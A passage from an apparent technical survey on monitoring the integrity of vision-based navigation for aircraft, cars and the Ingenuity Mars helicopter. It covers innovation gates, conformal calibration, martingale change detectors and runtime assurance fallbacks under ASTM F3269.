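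Martens also runs two filters in parallel, but uses one as a backup for the other. The main filter combines inertial sensors with satellites, the backup combines them with the camera, and each has its own chi-squared test. When the satellite filter fails its test, the camera filter takes over, starting from the last satellite solution that passed, so any undetected error in that solution remains. On the three-minute drive, the satellite filter failed its test for 102 of the 178 seconds, and both filters failed at once for 23 seconds.

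### Slow errors, repeated patterns and outdated maps

The innovation test works best on sudden, large errors. If every map match is wrong by half a standard deviation in the same direction, hardly any single match will reach a gate at three standard deviations, but the average of many innovations can reveal the offset. Martens describes a moving average of normalised innovations, each divided by its expected standard deviation. The average of 100 independent values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an offset of 0.5 stands out clearly. Averaging delays detection, since a system with one match every ten seconds needs almost 17 minutes to collect 100. Martens cites satellite-inertial monitoring that averaged over 30 minutes or more to find slowly growing faults.

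Even a long average of the innovations misses an error if the filter adapts to it. If a series of false matches drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, the filter can gradually change its velocity estimate by the same amount. Its predictions then drift along with the matches, the innovations average zero again, and after ten minutes the position estimate is 300 m off.

Visual odometry from a single camera has a related weakness. The camera gives the direction of travel but not the speed, so Martens multiplies the measured direction by the filter's own speed estimate. If the direction is right, the innovation is zero whatever the vehicle's true speed, so the test can detect a wrong direction but not a wrong speed. In the car test, the position error grew fastest on a long stretch at constant speed, where the measurements did not determine all the quantities in the filter.

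On repetitive terrain, a larger gate allows more plausible mismatches. If identical fields repeat every 250 m in both directions, a search circle with a radius of 16 m contains at most one candidate, while one with a radius of 530 m contains about 14. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* notes that such mismatches are hard to detect from appearance alone and can cause a large position error even if the software has located every feature in the image accurately. The survey also discusses ORB-SLAM3, a widely used mapping program that can find its place on an earlier map after losing track. The program does not calculate the risk of choosing the wrong place.

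An outdated map can produce errors too small for the gate to reject. If a road has moved 30 m sideways since the map was made, matching it shifts the estimated position by 30 m. With the 0.1 milli-g accelerometer, the gate is wide enough to accept this shift after two and a quarter minutes. Successive matches along the road will also agree with each other, because they all contain the same shift.

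### Altimeters, terrain and agreement between matches

An altimeter can check the scale of a camera estimate, and the camera estimate can help detect misleading altimeter readings. If visual odometry implies that the ground is 100 m below and a laser measures 80 m, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing them over uneven ground requires knowing where the laser beam should hit. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) describes a research system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that joins neighbouring visual features into triangles, calculates where the beam should meet a triangle, and compares the predicted distance with the measured one. During an outdoor test on Earth, the beam hit a street light 7 m high. A Mahalanobis distance gate rejected the reading, and the position estimate was unaffected.

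A height comparison can also test a map match. If the barometer gives an altitude of 820 m and the radar altimeter measures 600 m to the ground, the ground should be at 220 m, so a proposed match where the terrain map gives 260 m is suspicious. However, a 3 hectopascal change in air pressure shifts the barometric altitude by about 25 m, which could explain much of the difference. Comparing the rise and fall of the terrain along the flight path with the map removes such a constant offset. Neither comparison helps on flat farmland, because every candidate field has the same height.

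A third option is to wait for several matches before trusting any of them. If visual odometry drifts by 1% of the distance flown, two map matches 2 km apart should agree with the measured motion to within about 20 m. Suppose instead that the second match is false and falls at random in a circle with a radius of 530 m. The probability that it lands within 20 m of the place consistent with the first is

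$$\left(\frac{20}{530}\right)^2 \approx 0.0014.$$

Agreement between two matches is therefore strong evidence against random mistakes. It is much weaker evidence over a regular grid of fields, where one match shifted by a whole field makes the same shift likely in the next. The false matches then fit the aircraft's motion until it reaches a river, a village or another feature that breaks the pattern. The inertial uncertainty also keeps growing during the wait for a second match.

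Magnetic navigation needs no camera. *'MagNav' Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight* (Elezhar, 2026) describes a system that uses the natural magnetic signatures of the Earth's crust and works in darkness and bad weather. Fog or a newly built warehouse would not affect it, so its errors should have little in common with a camera's.

| Reference | What it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
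|---|---|---|
| Inertial prediction | Sudden jumps soon after a good fix | Slow drift, and large jumps after a long gap |
| Altimeter | Wrong scale or height | Horizontal errors over flat ground |
| Terrain height | A match at the wrong elevation | A match to similar terrain |
| Earlier map matches | Isolated false matches | A constant shift in all of them |
| Magnetic map | Errors caused by what the camera sees | Errors smaller than its own uncertainty |

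Designers cannot simply multiply the miss rates of these checks, because one cause can affect several of them. Using separate data sources helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. For example, if the terrain map and the satellite image share a positioning error of 30 m, a position estimate with the same error will match both.

### VAIPOSA, a safety cage for road vehicles

VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency, combined several kinds of check in one monitor. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues reported the results in 2026 in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (positioning, navigation and timing). The study used simulated cars, with GNSS as the second source of position, so it does not test GNSS-denied flight. It still shows in detail how such a monitor works.

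One part of the system computes an absolute position from satellites once per second. Another uses two neural networks to find and match points in stereo images, and estimates the car's movement five times per second. A "safety cage" gives each source a weight between 0 and 1, and an extended Kalman filter combines the two estimates.

The cage first applies fixed rules. It blocks the satellite position if the position's protection level exceeds a threshold based on the width of the road. It blocks the camera estimate if an image stays frozen for two seconds or a camera stops responding for ten. If low light persists, it switches to a network better suited to dark images. If the rules block both sources, the system sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

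A source that passes the rules gets a weight from a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-c)}},$$

where $x$ measures the source's current condition, $c$ is the midpoint of the curve and $k$ sets its steepness. For the camera, one such measure is the number of visual features divided by its average over the last ten steps. The weight is close to 1 when this ratio is above 0.75 and close to 0 when it is below 0.25. Two other measures track sudden increases in processing time and in the stated covariance. The camera's final weight is the lowest of the three, so a single bad sign is enough to reduce it.

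Comparing each value with its recent average makes the cage sensitive to sudden failures but not gradual ones. If the number of features fell by 3% at every step, the ratio would stay near 0.85 and this measure would barely reduce the weight, yet after 20 seconds 95% of the features would be gone. An aircraft flying from farmland into desert could lose features this way. A fixed minimum number of features would detect the loss, but the published rules do not include one.

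Gomez and colleagues generated 360 driving scenarios with different maps, weather and routes. Each contained one fault, either a loss of satellites or a camera that went black or froze. The table gives the root-mean-square position error over a whole run.

| System | Median over all runs | Mean over all runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Camera only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |
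| Both, fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Both, safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |

Combining the sources accounts for most of the improvement in a typical run. The cage matters more in the bad runs, where it reduced the worst error from 660 to 84 m. However, the highest median error of any run was larger with the cage (75 m) than with fixed weights (23 m).

The test also favoured the cage somewhat. One of the rules covers frozen images, which were among the simulated faults, and Gomez and colleagues tuned the parameters on some of the test scenarios. They acknowledge that simulation with a limited set of faults cannot replace tests on real vehicles.

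For an aircraft without GNSS, the cage would have to block the satellite source for the whole flight. Only the camera estimate would remain, and it drifts. The published design has nothing to replace it with because the system has no inertial sensors, which Gomez and colleagues plan to add.

### Ingenuity over featureless sand

The best-documented failure of camera navigation in flight happened on Mars to Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg NASA helicopter that made 72 flights there between April 2021 and January 2024. Grip, Lam and Bayard point out in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* that Mars has no satellite positioning and no strong magnetic field. The helicopter therefore had to navigate with its own sensors.

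Ingenuity's failure shows what happens when the ground has too little for a camera to track, a problem that a learned system would also face. It is not evidence about neural networks being confidently wrong, because Ingenuity's vision system, according to Delaune, selected and tracked points in the image with established hand-designed algorithms.

*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Kalman filter combined the tracked points with measurements from inertial sensors and a laser altimeter. The software treated the points in one image as temporary landmarks and compared later images with them. It chose new landmarks when too few points remained or they were badly distributed. Below 1 m, the helicopter switched off the camera and the altimeter because dust raised by the rotors could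 corrupt their measurements.

The vision system also assumed flat ground. According to Delaune, the drift was about 1 to 2% of the distance flown over the first five flights. On the ninth flight, over an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes, it reached 6.2%, or 38.5 m over a distance of 625 m. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a method that does not assume flat ground, meant for a later helicopter that could explore cliffs and craters.

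An earlier flight, the helicopter's sixth, had shown how a filter can damage a good estimate. About 54 seconds after takeoff, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the filter compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung through more than 20° in roll and pitch. It landed safely about 5 m from its target, partly because the software ignored the camera during the final descent. An innovation shows that the prediction and the measurement disagree but not why, and in this case the cause was the wrong timestamps.

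By December 2023, Ingenuity had reached an area of sand ripples. According to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*, the 70th flight crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground the helicopter had yet flown over and ended in a rough landing. On the 71st flight, navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. SpaceNews reports that the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, but without apparent damage.

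Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Images later showed severe damage to all four rotor blades.

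The investigators think navigation errors most likely caused a fast sideways landing on the slope of a ripple. The impact tilted the helicopter abruptly, and the blades broke under the load. They had little data and could not determine the exact order of events. SpaceNews reports that they also considered whether fatigue or unnoticed damage from the previous flight broke the blades just before touchdown.

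Rovers had met the same problem years earlier. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that visual odometry failed on the 235th Martian day of the Mars Exploration Rover mission because the camera's view contained too few useful features. According to the paper, operators on Earth avoid such failures by pointing a rover's cameras at ground with more texture. This method doesn't suit a helicopter, which cannot wait in flight for instructions from Earth.

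Counting image features is an easy way to detect bare sand, but over open water the shifting waves that Łysoń describes may keep the count high while the motion estimate is wrong. In either case, comparing the estimate with inertial measurements can reveal a disagreement for a short time.

For a landing, that time is very short. On Mars, where gravity is about 3.7 m/s², an uncorrected tilt error of 1° adds a false acceleration of 0.065 m/s². Over the 12 seconds between the loss of features and the end of Ingenuity's last flight, this would have produced a velocity error of about 0.8 m/s. The helicopter's design allowed for a sideways landing speed of about 0.5 m/s.

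## Setting an alarm threshold with a stated error rate

The alarm thresholds described so far came from curves fitted to image statistics, from Gaussian assumptions or from trial and error. Conformal calibration uses only the ranking of anomaly scores, so it works with any score, however crude, and it bounds the error rate under one main assumption. Video breaks that assumption. The usual version of the method also bounds false alarms, although missed detections are more dangerous.

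### Ranking a new score among old ones

Suppose a designer keeps $n$ images apart from training, all of which the network handled well, and computes the monitor's anomaly score for each. These images are the calibration set. In flight, the monitor scores a new image and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high. With $s_i$ for the calibration scores and $s$ for the new one, the p-value is

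$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If 2 of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. The monitor raises an alarm when $p \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm rate the designer chose.

The error bound follows from exchangeability, which means that every order of the $n+1$ images is equally probable, so the order carries no information. The new image is then as likely to have the highest score as the second highest or the lowest. An alarm requires it to rank among the top $\lfloor\varepsilon(n+1)\rfloor$, so if no scores are tied,

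$$P(p \le \varepsilon) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

Ties can only raise the p-value. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument for a detector that works on video clips. With 99 calibration images and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a good image causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five of 100, which happens 5% of the time. The scores can follow any distribution, so there is no curve to fit.

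With $n$ calibration images, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$. A monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 images, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

### Bounding missed detections takes examples of failure

The argument above involves only good images, so a monitor that ignored the camera and used a random number as its anomaly score would satisfy the bound exactly. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it would reject 5% of good estimates and miss 95% of hazardous ones.

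To bound missed detections, designers have to calibrate on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for warning systems in cars and robots. In its simplest form, the method collects $n$ hazardous errors, finds the lowest anomaly score among them and raises an alarm at that score or above. The monitor misses a new failure only if it scores lower than all $n$ earlier ones. If the failures are exchangeable, the probability of that is at most

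$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Certifying a miss rate therefore takes 19 failures for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, a rule based on ranks can meet the target only by raising some alarms regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove that, with $n$ failures, such a rule rejects at least a share $1-(n+1)\varepsilon$ of the good estimates, where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted miss rate. For a 5% target, the rule must reject at least half of the good estimates if there are nine failures, and at least 95% if there are none.

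These rates are averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, so a particular set of 19 may give a higher miss rate. If the failures are independent, the real miss rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 score above the lowest-scoring 5% of failures, which has probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5%, a designer needs 59 failures, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. To be equally sure of a miss rate below 0.1%, the designer needs 2,995.

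Failures are hard to collect in aviation. The integrity budget of Thys and colleagues allows the monitor to miss one landmark fault in a thousand and assumes these faults occur in $1.6\times10^{-4}$ of approaches. At that rate, recording 999 faults would take about 6.2 million approaches. A simulator can produce faults faster, but the bound then applies to simulated faults.

The bound on misses also does not limit the false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues tested a driver-warning system, using about 50 dangerous situations for calibration in most set-ups. They kept misses below their 5% limit, and false alarms were often below 1%. Their warning score was the predicted distance to the nearest car, which closely tracks the actual danger. But a map matcher that picks the wrong field with high confidence may produce the same anomaly score as a correct match. If one such failure is in the calibration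 set, the threshold drops to that score and the monitor rejects most good matches too.

### Why video breaks the assumption

Successive frames look alike, so thousands of them may contain little independent information. Suppose a designer records one minute at 15 frames per second on each of ten flights and calibrates on all 9,000 frames, and the anomaly score depends only on haze, which stays constant during a flight. A new flight has a 1 in 11 chance of being the haziest of the eleven. If it is, all its frames score higher than the 9,000 calibration frames and get a p-value of about 0.0001. A monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reject that whole flight even if the haze were harmless, so its real false-alarm rate would be 9%.

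Taking one frame from each flight would restore exchangeability, but it would leave only ten examples, too few to certify any rate below 1 in 11. The bound would then hold for any single frame of a new flight, but it would not limit how errors cluster within that flight. Luo and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable for an individual driver, who rarely gets into more than one dangerous situation. It is more serious for a navigation filter, because a monitor that accepts one wrong match will probably accept the next dozen.

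Frame-by-frame ranking can also miss faults that are visible only over time. If a camera freezes and repeats one ordinary image, every frame looks normal. Kaur and colleagues found that two detectors that score frames separately did poorly on this fault. Their detector reverses, shuffles or speeds up a short clip, then uses a network to predict which change was made. The network learned this task on normal clips, so a large error suggests that the motion in the clip is unusual. A clip of identical frames looks the same in any order, so the network can't reliably identify the change.

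### Accumulating evidence by betting

A monitor can also combine p-values over time. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the principle as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. One possible bet multiplies the money by

$$b(p) = \varepsilon\,p^{\varepsilon-1}$$

at each frame, where $\varepsilon$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. If p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, as they are for normal data, the average of $b(p)$ is 1 and the bet is fair. Statisticians call the gambler's money under fair bets a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs.

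With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three frames in a row with $p = 0.01$ turn one unit into 125. To limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole flight to 1%, the threshold is set at 100, so the alarm sounds at the third frame.

That works if the change happens immediately. During normal flight, the gambler typically loses about 18% of their money per frame and must win those losses back after a change. After 100 normal frames, the alarm takes 15 frames with $p = 0.01$ instead of three. After 1,000 normal frames, it takes 123, or about eight seconds of video.

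Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one starts just after the change with its share intact. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same lasting limit on false alarms can avoid that growth. In tests on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, where the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal examples, their detector found it two to five times faster than earlier martingale methods.

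The method also ranks new scores against a fixed reference set. If the monitor added each new frame to the set, foggy frames would gradually accumulate there and later ones would look ordinary. But a fixed set is only a sample, so its p-values may average slightly above or below the expected 0.5, and the bets could then win on normal data. The method therefore subtracts an allowance for this error from each bet. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence that the allowance is large enough, the average p-value has to move more than about 0.04 from 0.5 before the bets gain on average.

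The false-alarm limit still assumes that scores are independent during normal operation. On a hazy but harmless flight, hundreds of similar frames count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) avoids this assumption with a method that bets against a model's prediction for each next step, given what has happened so far. The data can depend on the past as long as the model describes that dependence correctly. For an aircraft, the model would have to predict how anomaly scores change from frame to frame, including how long haze lasts.

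### The detector of Cai and Koutsoukos

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, built a practical martingale detector for cars. It uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can rebuild the same image in several slightly different ways. For each frame at time $t$, the detector makes $N$ rebuilt versions, uses each one's reconstruction error as an anomaly score and turns it into a p-value $p_{t,k}$. It then combines them, averaging over all values of $\varepsilon$ to avoid having to choose one:

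$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\,p_{t,k}^{\,\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon.$$

Many small p-values make $M_t$ very large, so the experiments used its logarithm. A running total $S_t$ starts at zero and follows the rule

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta\right).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets the total to zero. Subtracting $\delta$ keeps the total near zero on normal frames, and the floor at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a negative total that would delay the next alarm. With $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$, each frame with $\log M_t = 20$ adds 14 to the total, so a run of such frames starting from zero triggers the alarm at the twelfth frame.

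A second version uses a network that maps familiar images close to a single point, and it scores each image by its distance from that point. This version combines the p-values of the last $N$ frames and compares the result directly with a threshold.

In the main experiment, a simulated car approached a stationary one from about 100 m at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The network had been trained on dry weather and light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. Of 200 test runs, 108 stayed within that range and 92 exceeded it. In one of the rainier runs, the distance error reached almost 9 m and the cars collided. The table shows how the threshold affected false alarms and the average delay between the rain passing 20 and the alarm, at 20 frames per second.

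| Version | $N$ | $\tau$ | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, $\delta = 5$ | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.9 frames |
| Autoencoder, $\delta = 5$ | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames |
| Distance from centre | 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames |
| Distance from centre | 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames |
| Distance from centre | 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames |
| Distance from centre | 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames |

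All six settings detected every run with too much rain. Raising the threshold eliminated the remaining false alarms but delayed detection by one to three frames. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 63 m during a delay of 18 frames (0.9 seconds). Weighting the autoencoder's errors by how much each part of the image influenced the distance estimate increased the delay to between 21 and 24 frames.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the detectors on real driving data. A network trained on a cloudy motorway drive estimated changes of heading on a sunny drive through residential streets. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 normal sequences, and the average delay ranged from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but the change was large because both the weather and the surroundings differed.

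None of these settings has a certified error rate. The $N$ rebuilt versions come from the same frame, so their p-values are not independent. With the simple bet at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ten versions that all have $p = 0.01$ would multiply the money by $5^{10}$, almost ten million, even though about one normal frame in a hundred is that unusual. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values are neither independent nor uniform. They chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings that gave few false alarms and short delays on the test runs.

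The paper's printed p-value formula also lacks the added 1, so an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets $p = 0$, which makes $M_t$ infinite. Even without the tuning, zero false alarms in 108 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. One run described in the paper lasted seven seconds. If that was typical, a 2.7% rate would mean a false alarm every four or five minutes.

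### Runway boxes with a stated coverage

Designers can also calibrate the size of the network's errors, which gives a region around each estimate instead of an alarm. If the 95th smallest error among 99 calibration fixes is 40 m, a new fix from the same source has at least a 95% probability of being within 40 m of the true position. This is the usual form of conformal prediction, and the probability is called the coverage.

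Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around runways. In a typical landing system, the next network receives only the part of the image inside the box, so a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can spoil the pose estimate. They trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images from the LARD dataset and evaluated the enlarged boxes on images from a 2,315-image test set that included real footage.

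Researchers measured how far the runway extended beyond each side of the box and chose a margin for that side to cover most cases. A box fails if any of its four sides is wrong, so they divided the 30% failure rate they allowed for boxes equally among the sides, which gives 7.5% per side.

The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or proportional to the box's size. These rates exceed the 70% target because several sides often fail together. The margins averaged only 7 to 12 pixels per side. But about one box in four still cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for landing. A 99.9% target would allow each side to fail in only 0.025% of cases, and at least 3,999 calibration boxes would be required to set the margins.

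The coverage applies only to boxes that the software has matched to a runway, so it excludes runways that the detector missed. The 70% is an average over real and synthetic images, so coverage on the real images alone could be lower.

### Calibrating on synthetic images and flying with real ones

Labelled images are much easier to render than to photograph. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured what happens when designers calibrate on rendered images and then use a real camera. Their network marks 11 known points on a satellite, much as a landing system marks the corners of a runway. If it marks point $k$ at $q_k$ with confidence $c_k$, and the point is really at $y_k$, the score of the whole image is

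$$s = \max_k\; c_k\,\|y_k - q_k\|.$$

The calibration gives a limit $\tau$ on this score. Each point then gets a disk of radius $\tau/c_k$, which is larger where the network is less confident. Because the score uses the worst point, the limit covers all 11 points at once, and the error rate doesn't have to be divided among them. The pose set contains every pose that would place all the points inside their disks. An empty set serves as an alarm. A nonempty set that excludes the true pose is a silent failure.

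They calibrated on synthetic images and tested on 9,531 photographs of a satellite model, taken in a laboratory under diffuse or direct light.

| Target coverage | Diffuse light: coverage | Diffuse light: silent failures | Direct light: coverage | Direct light: silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | not given | 96.8% | not given |
| 90% | 80.4% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 40.9% |
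| 70% | 10.4% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% |

The guarantee failed badly on real images at 90%. It held at 95% only because the limit, taken from the extreme tail of the synthetic scores, happened to exceed most of the real scores. A test at 95% alone would have suggested that the guarantee carried over to real images.

To fix this, Chenni and colleagues used a second network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the photographs while keeping the satellite's position and shape, so the labels remained valid. With a target of 90%, coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, and silent failures fell to about 3%. But the disks became much larger. In the paper's two examples, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

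The translation network had also been trained on the test photographs, without their labels. Designers of an aircraft system would need pictures from the conditions it will meet, and they could not measure the remaining loss of coverage unless those pictures were labeled.

An error rate is also harder to guarantee over a long chain of estimates. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, start with conformal bounds on measured landmarks and calculate sets that contain the true positions of the robot and the landmarks whenever those bounds hold. If each of 100 steps relies on a bound with 99% coverage, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 100%, so the separate bounds guarantee nothing about the whole chain.

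### 95% on average and 55% at dusk

Coverage can be poor in some conditions even if every assumption holds. Suppose 90% of a fleet's images come from daytime and 10% from dusk, in the calibration set as well as in service. A map matcher gives every fix the same 40 m limit, which covers 99.5% of errors by day and 54.5% at dusk. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.545 = 0.95.$$

The stated 95% coverage is correct as an average over the fleet, but an aircraft that flies its whole route at dusk has only 54.5% coverage. It gets no warning of this because the limit is still 40 m. If dusk made up only 5% of the images, coverage at dusk could be zero and the average could still be 95%. False-alarm rates have the same weakness, since an average of 5% could be 0.5% by day and 45.5% at dusk.

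Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, looked for this effect in videos from head-mounted cameras in kitchens. Coverage was about 90% overall but only about 60% on the hardest quarter of frames, which they defined as the frames with the largest errors. With a single limit, all the misses are among the largest errors, so if 10% of all frames miss, 40% of that quarter must miss, leaving 60% coverage even if the errors are pure chance. Better evidence is that these frames also had more camera movement, more than twice as much for one participant.

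They propose predicting how difficult each frame is and scaling the limit accordingly. They tested this on a simple method that extrapolates the camera's past motion. Coverage of the hardest quarter of frames rose from 73–78% to 88–93%, while overall coverage barely changed. This is a real improvement, because the wider limits cover many of the large errors. But it depends on the difficulty predictor, which could rate an unfamiliar kind of frame as easy.

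*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) cites a proof that a finite calibration set cannot guarantee 95% coverage for every individual image unless the region includes every possible answer. Designers can instead divide the conditions into groups in advance and calibrate each group separately, which gives 95% coverage both by day and at dusk. Each group then needs at least 19 examples, or 999 for 99.9% coverage. Three levels of light, four types of terrain and four seasons make 48 groups, which would take at least 912 examples for 95% and 47,952 for 99.9%. Frames from the same flight would together count for little more than one example.

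A separate limit for dusk corrects the stated uncertainty but does not make the position more accurate. If the limit must be 300 m to cover 95% of the errors at dusk, the aircraft might still use the fix in cruise, but 300 m far exceeds the 40 m horizontal alert limit of an LPV-200 approach.

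## What the aircraft can do after an alarm

An alarm removes a doubtful position estimate without replacing it. A car can usually pull over, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a hovering drone slowly drifts once it loses its position estimate.

Landing at once can be more dangerous than flying on. Suppose a monitor rejects a drone's camera estimate over a suburb where roads cover 30% of the ground. A field 100 m wide, with water on both sides, lies 40 seconds ahead. With a consumer-grade accelerometer bias of 0.03 m/s², the sideways uncertainty after 40 seconds is 24 m, so the drone would miss the field about 4% of the time, while landing immediately would put it on a road 30% of the time. If the field were 90 seconds away, the drone would miss it about 68% of the time, so landing immediately would be safer.

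Detection alone cannot prevent harm, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. In all 30 failures listed in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback activated but was not capable enough to rescue the drive, so a better monitor would not have helped much.

### Runtime assurance and ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, trusted function takes over when a more capable but less trusted one misbehaves. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this design for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The untrusted part, such as a neural network, is the "complex function". A safety monitor checks its output or the behaviour of the whole aircraft. If either crosses a trigger threshold, a switch replaces the complex function's output with that of a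 "recovery function", which may be software or a human.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" that control engineers proposed in 1998. They explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of design assurance that the task requires of the complex function. This is hard to meet in camera navigation because many of the monitors that examine images are themselves neural networks. An inertial prediction is easier to assure, but it catches only some errors.

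The standard also defines coverage. Let $M$ be the operating points at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $R$ those at which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system covers only

$$M \cap R.$$

A monitor may detect a false map match while the aircraft is low in a mountain valley, but inertial navigation may be too inaccurate to guide it out. Designers then have to add another recovery function or forbid flight there.

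A fallback also has to work in the conditions that made the network unreliable. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car that switches from learned perception to a separate path of rule-based algorithms. An aircraft could similarly switch from learned map matching to hand-designed visual odometry. This would help when an image is merely unlike the training data, but not when the lens is dirty, because the dirt degrades the input to both methods.

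### Taxiing testbeds

Engineers have tried the design mostly on taxiing aircraft, where the fallback can be to brake. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration based on the 2017 edition of F3269, with several different monitors around a network used for taxiing. Cofer reports that the first phase of the project used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a network with a simulated defect, and that the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the aim is to allow surprises in the network but prevent them from affecting safety.

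*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a similar system from NASA and Boeing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. The proposed fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which continues from the last known position using speed and direction, to stopping and contacting a remote operator.

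In simulated runs, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow had moved into view. A monitor that stopped the aircraft whenever the network was unreliable would leave it stationary for most of the day.

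He and colleagues also simulated dirt on the lens. Dirt in many parts of the image did no harm, but dirt near the horizon or the front wheel could make the system fail. Their monitor therefore compares the dirt's location with a map of these sensitive areas, so that the aircraft doesn't stop for a harmless spot.

### Recovery sets

Stopping works as a fallback because a stationary aircraft stays on the runway without a camera. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, generalise this property. A recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a set of safe states that the aircraft can remain in using only the sensors that still work:

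$$f\big(x,\ \pi_R(g(x)),\ w\big) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

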